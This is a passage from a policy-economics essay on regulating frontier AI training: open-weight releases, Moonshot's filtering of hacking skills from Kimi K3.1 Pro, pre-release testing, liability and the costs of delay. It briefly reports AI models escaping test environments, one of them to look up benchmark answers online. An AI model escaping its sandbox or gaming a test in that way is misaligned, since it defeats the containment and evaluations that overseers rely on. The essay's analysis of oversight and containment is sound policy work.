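Finally, a user with their own copy of a model doesn't depend on the developer. When American officials made Anthropic suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026, customers had to find a substitute. A hospital running its own copy of an open model would not have been affected. Mozilla gives smaller examples, including a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with too few speakers to attract commercial developers. Such users are many and scattered, so they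 have little influence over whether a developer releases its weights.

### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's predecessor, K3, had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up the answers online. Moonshot built the new model by training K3 much further, and its engineers noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws.

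Moonshot had not set out to teach the model hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the ability to security-related text in the general training data and security exercises in the later trial-and-error training. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on all the data. For each task, a model received a program's source code, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and up to three attempts to take control of the program. The targets included the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The full version succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version on 81 percent. K3 had managed 33.3 percent, and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash managed 85.7 percent.

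The filter had a modest effect, preventing 9.5 of the 57.2 points that further training would have added to K3's score, or about a sixth. How much this hinders an attacker depends on the attack. If a break-in needs three such exploits in a row, the chance of success falls from 74 to 53 percent. If the attacker needs only one exploit and can choose between two flaws, the chance falls from 99 to 96 percent. These figures treat each task as independent, which overstates the attacker's chances if the model fails on the same kinds of flaw.

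Rival models reduce the effect further. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), imagined an island where each family maintains its own stretch of sea wall. Water comes in at the lowest stretch, so a family gains nothing by building higher than its least careful neighbour. Likewise, an attacker can download the most dangerous open model, which on Moonshot's test was DeepSeek's, at 85.7 percent. Filtering K3.1 Pro from 90.5 down to 85.7 percent kept the highest available score from rising, but lowering it a further 4.7 points made no difference to an attacker who could use either model.

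An economist would expect this of voluntary care. Moonshot had its own reasons for bearing some cost to protect strangers, including pressure from Washington and the embarrassment over K3, but little reason to go much further alone. Other developers do less. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind closed models in ability but far behind them in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

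Moonshot says its open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's comparison with a model from June broadly supports this, since Moonshot published the weights about five months later. But Moonshot's principle allows open models to be as good at hacking as the closed models already on the market, so the limit rises as closed models improve, with no fixed maximum. It also treats a supervised closed model and an unsupervised open one as equally risky.

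Outsiders can test how the released weights behave, including how much it would cost to train the missing skills back in, but they can't check the most important comparison, between the filtered and unfiltered versions, because Moonshot wrote the test and hasn't published the unfiltered one.

### Rules that apply before publication

A useful test before release has to examine the model without its safeguards, because that is what criminals would have afterwards. OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes training a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The copy was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3 and added little to what other open models could do. The experiment measures marginal risk almost directly, and a developer can run it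 for a small share of the cost of training. Requiring it would change the behaviour of developers who skip it and would cost the others very little.

Delaying an open-weight release is worthwhile when defenders will use the time. Suppose closed models learn to find a new kind of software flaw in January, and defenders need until the end of June to repair the affected systems. An open model with the same skill would be worth $300 million a month to users, but would let criminals do $500 million of damage a month until the repairs are complete. Publishing it on 1 April instead of 1 July would cost society a net $600 million. But if a rival publishes an equally able model on 1 May, waiting prevents only April's net loss of $200 million. If nobody is making the repairs, waiting only postpones the damage.

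Moonshot already leaves a short interval of this kind. It offered K3.1 Pro online for 12 days before releasing the weights, so outside testers could examine the model while Moonshot could still withhold them. British and American testers used the equivalent interval for K3, but AISI's comparison for K3.1 Pro appeared more than a month after publication. A fixed interval of, say, 60 days would make such testing routine.

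Filtering training data works better when it starts early. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a small model's training data from the beginning. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than safeguards added at the end can withstand. It could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt. Moonshot filtered only the later stages because K3's original training was already complete. Filtering is also harder for hacking than for virology, because understanding how programs fail makes a model a better programmer. A regulator should therefore limit what the finished model can do after retraining and let the developer decide whether filtering is the cheapest way to meet that limit.

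### Rules that apply afterwards

Once the weights are public, a government can still regulate the people who modify or host them. The European Union gives a developer's duties to a company that modifies a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. This threshold suits a company that builds a new product on an open model, but a criminal can train away the safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computing power and would not register anyway.

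Hosts are easier to regulate. K3's file is 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so running it takes several of the most expensive AI chips. Most criminals would have to rent those chips from a cloud company or use a service that already runs the model. A duty on hosts to watch for obvious attacks and close the accounts responsible would have covered the campaign that Unit 42 uncovered, if DeepSeek had been subject to it. The duty would not stop spies with their own data centers, and it would become less effective as smaller models become more capable.

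Subsidising defence works regardless of who published the model. Much of the world's software depends on free components that volunteers maintain, and the security of those components is a public good. Governments could pay maintainers to fix flaws and deliver updates faster, and could buy vaccines and DNA screening for the same reason. This spending also protects against thieves, abuse of closed models and attackers who use no AI. But a subsidy can't help a victim who never installs the update.

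### When the leading developers are in China

The strongest open-weight model in December 2026 is Chinese, and a US rule can't stop its developer, Moonshot, from publishing. On 3 December, Raschka found that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had a general score of 337 and Amazon's Ergo had 323, a gap of about three months. Ergo therefore probably adds very little to what a criminal can already do, unless its hacking or biology skills are unusually strong. Banning American releases like Ergo would prevent almost no harm and would remove their benefits, including an alternative to Chinese models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

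A ban on using Chinese weights inside the United States would be even less effective against crime, because hackers would ignore it while hospitals and security firms obeyed. European law covers foreign developers who place models on the European market, and the European Commission can order them to withdraw or recall a model. The threat of losing European customers might persuade Moonshot to test more before publishing, but a recall order after release would not remove copies already downloaded.

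Governments have more influence over what Chinese developers can build. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation, and of having access to advanced Nvidia chips that American export controls restrict. If the first accusation is true, closed developers can lengthen the lag between closed and open models by detecting customers who copy their models in bulk. They already want to, since copying loses them business, but each ignores the benefit to defenders everywhere, who would have more time to prepare. A modest duty to detect bulk copying and share evidence of it could correct for this.

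The Chinese government could bind Moonshot, and it has some reason to, because criminals in China can download the same weights and an epidemic would spread across borders. Both countries could agree to test models for biological weapons skills before their developers publish the weights. Neither would have to slow down, and each could check the other's work by testing the published weights.

Without such an agreement, a sensible American rule would be narrow. A developer would test a retrained copy of its model and withhold the weights only if the copy exceeded both the best open model already available and a fixed limit for biology and hacking. Ergo would probably pass. An American company's model that was well ahead of K3.1 Pro at hacking might not, and withholding it could still prevent harm because nobody else would yet have released anything as dangerous.

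## Could intervention cost more than it saves?

A rule aimed at a real market failure still has to do better than the imperfect market it replaces, as Demsetz argued. This comparison is harder for frontier training than for a dye works, because training also produces large benefits for outsiders that nobody pays the developer for. A rule that slows training to protect outsiders also delays those benefits, and the officials who write it can make mistakes.

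### The benefits developers don't collect

A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep the saving as profit until rivals copy it. Competition then passes the saving on to customers through lower prices. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value they created.

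The 2.2 percent figure is an average for the whole economy, and frontier developers may keep a larger share of the benefits they create. At 2.2 percent, Anthropic's market value of $1.75 trillion would imply that the company will create about $80 trillion of benefits. Its investors probably expect it to keep more than 2.2 percent.

For regulators, the return on the last dollar of research matters more than the average return. Bloom and colleagues found that the benefits of shared knowledge far outweigh the business companies take from each other. They separated the two effects by comparing companies by the technologies they patent and by the industries they sell in. A company gains knowledge when companies with similar patents do more research, and loses customers when companies selling in similar industries do. Researchers can tell the effects apart because some companies, such as a chip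 maker and a computer maker, may patent similar technologies but sell to different buyers.

*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the exercise with 1,985 American companies and data up to 2015. The last dollar of research returned 57.7 percent to society and 13.6 percent to the company that spent it. The gap may be smaller, because the benefit of neighbours' knowledge to a company's market value fell by two-thirds when the paper used only research encouraged by tax credits, a cleaner test of cause and effect. Frontier developers also keep more of their methods secret than companies that patent, which may narrow the gap further.

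If a tax on computing power leads a developer to drop a $100 million project with these returns, society loses $57.7 million a year for as long as the results would have stayed useful, but the developer bears only $13.6 million of that loss. A developer's complaints about a rule can therefore understate its cost. But if the project also carried a yearly chance of just 1 in 100,000 of causing Ball's $5 trillion attack, the expected damage would be $50 million a year, more than the $44.1 million a year that outsiders would have gained. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so nobody can say which externality is larger for a given project.

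Governments can avoid that question by treating the two externalities separately. A research subsidy rewards the useful work, and a requirement to seal test machines prevents some of the accidents while leaving nearly all of the useful work unaffected. A tax or cap on training reduces both the useful work and the accidents.

### What a delay costs users

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated what AI chatbots are worth to their users. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum from $1 to $500. The average user would have wanted about $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, this comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

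Sellers collected far less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue at $14.2 billion in 2025. Even if Americans had paid all of it and sellers had had no costs, sellers would have received about 11 percent of the value that year.

The survey was hypothetical. Half of the users would have given up the tools for about $11.50, so the total depends on a minority of enthusiasts. On the other hand, 12 percent refused even $500, and the calculation omits any value above that. The larger problem for a debate about training is that the survey asked about losing every AI tool, whereas a rule on training would leave existing models in place and delay the next one.

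The next model may add less value than one would expect from the total. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* updated the estimate to $183 billion in July 2026, but the growth since March came from new users. The value per user fell slightly over that period, even though developers released stronger models.

Suppose the next generation of models would make AI 20 percent more valuable to American consumers. A rule that delayed it by 75 days would cost them about $7.5 billion, so it would have to cut the chance of Ball's attack by 0.15 percentage points to pay for itself. If the next generation added only 2 percent, the rule would have to cut the chance by 0.015 percentage points. Neither figure includes losses to businesses or foreign users, or delays to scientific discoveries.

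Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, argues in *Regulating AI* that regulators should explicitly count the losses from delaying AI, including cancer deaths from slower drug discovery and road deaths from later self-driving cars. He is right that a regulator who counts only the risks of AI will regulate too much. But he exaggerates when he describes the European approach as delaying AI until someone has proved it absolutely safe. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses and lets companies sell most other systems without such proof.

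### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows that people should sometimes adopt a more promising technology more slowly if it also does more damage when it goes wrong.

In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology of quality *Q_O* or a new one of quality *Q_N*, which improves faster. The new technology may have a disastrous flaw. If the disaster happens, each sector *i* that uses the new technology suffers damage of *δ_i Q_N* a year. With probability *η* the sector cannot switch back, and the damage continues forever.

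Let *μ* be the chance that the flaw exists, given that no disaster has happened yet, and *λ* the yearly rate at which it would cause one. Let *ρ* be the discount rate, and *g_O* and *g_N* the growth rates of the two technologies. If both produce output equal to their quality, society should let sector *i* adopt the new one only when

*Q_N* − *Q_O* > *μλη* [ *Q_O*/(*ρ* − *g_O*) + (*δ_i* − 1)*Q_N*/(*ρ* − *g_N*) ].

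The left side is this year's extra output, and the right side is the yearly chance that a disaster traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose. Waiting makes adoption more attractive because the new technology's lead over the old one grows and each year without a disaster makes a hidden flaw less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance of a flaw that would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without one, that chance falls to about 8 percent.

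They also assume a discount rate of 4 percent, growth of 2 percent for the old technology, and a 50 percent chance that a sector is trapped. The table applies the formula to those numbers. The last row changes one assumption, so that trapped sectors escape after ten years.

| Yearly damage in a disaster | Wait if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Wait if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the sector's output, forever | 18 years | 9 years |
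| Three times its output, forever | 35 years | 48 years |
| Three times its output, for ten years | 13 years | 6 years |

Faster growth shortens the wait when the damage is modest but lengthens it when the damage is large and permanent. A yearly loss that starts at $1, grows by 2.6 percent a year and never ends is worth about $71 today. If it grows by 3.8 percent, it is worth $500, because growth then almost cancels the discount rate. If the loss stops after ten years, it is worth $9 or $10 at either growth rate, and faster growth no longer lengthens the wait. The longer wait therefore depends on permanent damage and on growth that stays just below the discount rate forever.

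The model also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In Gans's model, people learn by using it, so he usually advised speeding up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they assumed that damage ranges from one to five times output. So they have shown that slow adoption can be the right policy, but not how slow it should be. Their argument also concerns which sectors should use AI and when, so it supports rules on use more than rules on training.

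In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers an AI that brings economic growth of 10 percent a year but also a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year. Under one common assumption about how quickly extra income loses its value, he finds that people should run the AI for about 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, they should accept only a small risk, unless AI also lengthens their lives.

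In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn both by waiting and by using the technology. They propose capping how much a developer may scale up in each period, with the regulator raising or lowering the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this cap gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer privately knows and however much more it likes risk than society does. A developer that is more eager to scale up than the public will normally go as fast as the cap allows. If it goes slower, it has probably learned something worrying, so its caution benefits the public too.

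The proof covers only developers that like risk more than the public does and know at least as much as the regulator. It doesn't establish where the cap should start. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments was premature and that policy action may still be some way off.

### How rules have gone wrong

Established companies often come to support regulation. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) described Chicago's filthy slaughterhouses, Congress required federal inspectors in meatpacking plants. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), the biggest packers first opposed inspection, then supported it on the condition that taxpayers paid, because it would restore customers' trust. The new requirements burdened smaller competitors more. Capture of this kind can still bring a net benefit, since people also got cleaner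 meat.

The same thing could happen in AI because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If obeying a law takes 20 people at $400,000 each, it costs $8 million a year. That is 1.6 percent of revenue for a developer with sales of $500 million and 0.016 percent for one with sales of $50 billion. California and New York limit the problem by applying the full duties only to larger developers. A licence is more dangerous than a reporting duty, because a newcomer can't start without one and incumbents can lobby over who gets one. Furman compares such licences with American certificate-of-need laws, under which a hospital may need the state's permission to expand.

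Cochrane's main objection to approving models before release was censorship, and China provides an example. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI services that could influence opinion, and the rules require output to uphold "core socialist values". A democracy would write different rules, but American officials have also used prior approval to control content. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Ohio's film board decide which films people could see, and the Court did not give films constitutional protection until 1952.

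In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the court required such boards to decide quickly and to justify a ban before a judge. An AI law could copy those safeguards and restrict the regulator to judging models on their measured abilities in biology and hacking. Rejecting an approval law would not remove the danger either, because the government already used export controls to hold back Anthropic's models in 2026.

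Some rules outlast the technology they were written for. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle on the road, and limited its speed to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament wrote the law for steam engines of up to 14 tons, after carriage operators and railways had lobbied for restrictions. It also applied to the light motor cars of the 1890s until Parliament relaxed it in 1896.

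Many writers blame the act for Britain's late start in car making, though Lindsey reports this view without trying to prove it. The usual claim that it set the industry back 30 years is too strong. Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler introduced their petrol cars in Germany only in the mid-1880s, so the law could have delayed British versions by about a decade.

Technical thresholds can also become too narrow over time. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Lindsey cites a forecast that 10²⁶ operations would cost $155 million in 2024 but $31 million by 2029. The bill let officials adjust the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, so it would gradually have exempted the models it was meant to cover.

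Excessive caution has also caused deaths. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by the coal plants that replaced them. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 147 studies, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that genetically modified crops had raised yields by 22 percent and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. European farmers have gone without most of these gains. Both estimates show that caution can do harm, though not that every nuclear or crop safety rule was a mistake.

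Courts can cause such losses too. Gans cites research showing that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a legal dispute raised the possibility of wider product liability. Suppliers of ordinary plastics had been sued over implants that contained their materials, and some stopped selling to implant makers. If victims of an AI attack could sue the companies that supplied the chips or cloud computing, those companies might also refuse to serve small developers.

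### When safety rules paid

Steamboat law is the best-known early success of American safety regulation, though it took three attempts. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. Within three months Congress passed a law that required inspections but didn't define a safe boiler, and it left local judges to choose the inspectors. People who understood steamboats usually had a financial interest in them, so judges struggled to find inspectors who were both qualified and independent.

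Congress passed a more precise law in 1852. It required inspectors to test each boiler by pumping water into it under pressure, which reveals a weak boiler without blowing it up, and it required engineers and pilots to prove their competence. Lindsey concludes that steamboats became safer. But local enforcement remained weak, and in 1865 the *Sultana*, which was overloaded and had a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed more than 1,700 people. A third law, in 1871, set up a national inspection service, whose duties the Coast Guard still performs.

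Lindsey concludes from this that AI laws need precise standards and a central regulator. The history supports Cochrane at least as well, since Congress learned what to require from decades of accidents. It also shows how much regulation depends on a good test. The water test was cheap and directly measured the hazard that killed people. Regulators could check a sealed test machine just as directly, but they have no such test of a model's goals.

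Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, is a better example of caution helping before the harm was known. About 10,000 affected babies were born worldwide, but fewer than 20 of them in the United States, because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence and never approved the drug. Congress then tightened the approval rules in 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half, with no sign that the missing drugs were mostly bad. So the approval process prevented a disaster under the looser rules, and the stricter rules may have cost more than they saved.

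### What compliance has cost so far

There is little measured evidence on what AI rules cost, partly because the American state laws are so new. The best-known figure for Europe is a 2021 European Commission forecast that complying with its proposed AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system, such as hiring software, or about 4 percent of the system's €170,000 price. That forecast is a poor guide to the cost of compliance for a frontier model.

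Furman writes that European AI rules have slowed AI there, but the study he cites is from 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. It finds that investors made fewer deals with European technology start-ups after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's privacy law, took effect in 2018. The GDPR is still a useful warning. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15 percent when the law took effect, and that the vendor market became 17 percent more concentrated because websites tended to keep the largest vendors.

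Paperwork is probably a minor expense in frontier training. If four developers each spent $8 million a year on compliance, the total would be $32 million, less than half a percent of the $7.5 billion that a 75-day delay would cost American consumers in the earlier example. A regulator worried about costs should therefore focus most on anything that delays developers.

### Would training move abroad?

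Training is easier to move than a steel mill, because a developer can send its data anywhere and its customers need not live nearby. But wherever it trains, the developer needs scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and skilled workers. How easily it can avoid a rule by moving also depends on whom the rule covers. A tax on computation inside the United States gives an American company a reason to rent a data center in another country. A company can avoid a rule that applies to American companies wherever they train only by moving the company itself, and it can't avoid a rule on models sold to Americans by moving.

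No one has good data on how many developers would leave. Climate policy offers a rough guide, since a factory can escape a carbon price by moving. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) combined published simulations and found that, on average, 14 percent of the emissions a group of countries cut would reappear elsewhere. Studies of what companies actually did under Europe's carbon market have mostly found less.

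Relocation matters more for catastrophic risk than for carbon, because a ton of carbon does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, while a careless laboratory abroad might be more dangerous than the one it replaces. Suppose a rule cuts the risk from training that stays by a fraction *c*, a share *m* moves abroad or loses its business to foreign rivals, and training there is *k* times as risky as it was at home. World risk falls only if

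*m* < *c*/(*c* + *k* − 1).

If the rule cuts the risk of domestic training by 40 percent, and foreign training is as risky as domestic training was before the rule, the rule reduces world risk unless all training moves abroad. If foreign training is twice as risky, the rule helps only if less than 29 percent moves. If it is five times as risky, the limit is 9 percent, and a 14 percent shift, comparable to carbon leakage, would raise world risk by 22 percent.

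Rules that cost developers little are safer by this measure, since a developer is unlikely to move its laboratory to avoid filing incident reports. Some rules also reduce risk abroad. A security standard that stops spies from stealing an American model keeps it from foreign developers who would have taken less care with it.

Small countries have less room to act alone. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that Britain lacks America's direct influence over AI companies and the EU's power to shape markets. It still recommends a flexible British regulator for the most advanced AI. A strict British limit on training, however, would probably send Google DeepMind's largest training runs elsewhere. The United States has the most leverage, because several leading developers and most designers of the chips they use are American.

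### What a regulator would have to know

In theory, a tax can correct the incentives in Acemoglu and Lensman's model exactly. The right tax on sector *i* equals the expected damage that the companies there ignore, or *μλη*(*δ_i* − *γ_i*)*Q_N*/(*ρ* − *g_N*), where *γ_i* is the part of the damage they bear themselves. Suppose a sector would suffer damage of three times its output, and its companies would bear 1.73 of the three. The first-year tax would be 45 percent of output if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 317 percent if it grows by 3.8 percent. Nobody can forecast growth over decades to within one percentage point, so officials could not set this tax with any confidence.

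Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler policy, which lets less dangerous sectors adopt freely and makes the others wait until a fixed date. Officials mainly need to rank sectors by potential harm and choose a cut-off and a date. A single tax on every sector can't achieve the same result if the companies that would cause the most damage expect to bear little of that damage, because they would still adopt early.

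The instruments proposed for frontier training vary just as widely in what they demand of officials.

| Instrument | What officials must know | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, notice to victims, protection for whistleblowers | What counts as an incident | Some wasted staff time, or missed incidents |
| Containment and security standards | Which precautions work against escape and theft | Money spent on useless precautions |
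| Liability | After the harm, who caused it and how much damage it did | Victims go unpaid, or developers avoid useful work |
| Compulsory insurance | How much cover to require, and whether insurers can judge risk | Premiums that don't reward care |
| Test before an open-weight release | How a retrained copy compares with models people can already download | A harmless model withheld, or a dangerous one published for good |
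| Cap on computing power | The scale at which risk rises steeply, now and in later years | Useful models blocked, or dangerous small ones missed |
| Tax equal to expected harm | The odds and size of the harm from each unit of training | Too much or too little training |
| Speed limit or compulsory wait | The value of faster progress, the odds of harm and how much people learn meanwhile | Every user waits |
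| Approval of each model | The model's benefits and dangers, and how reliable the tests are | A valuable model lost, or false reassurance |

Officials can use the instruments in the first two rows without forecasting a catastrophe. If containment standards cost the whole industry $500 million a year, they would be worth having if they cut the yearly chance of Ball's attack by 0.01 percentage points, and they would also prevent smaller accidents like the one at Hugging Face. If the standards proved useless, society would lose $500 million a year until the government repealed them.

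Liability also requires little from officials in advance. In a separate paper, Gans finds that rules applied after a harm, especially liability, work better than prior restrictions in many cases. A court can judge a known accident instead of having to guess at a future one, as a regulator must. This advantage disappears when a loss is too large for any developer to pay.

Yun (2024) warns in *The Folly of AI Regulation* that early rules can also crowd out better private arrangements. For example, if officials prescribe a detailed safety test, insurers and large customers have less reason to develop a better one. A standard that sets only the required result leaves them more room to do so.

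Furman would leave AI to the regulators that already oversee particular industries, because the FDA knows medicine and the Federal Aviation Administration knows aircraft. This limits how much regulators must learn, and it works well for an AI that reads X-rays or lands a plane. But no industry regulator was responsible for an unreleased model that escaped from a test at OpenAI, so somebody would have to learn enough about frontier training to check that developers contain their models.
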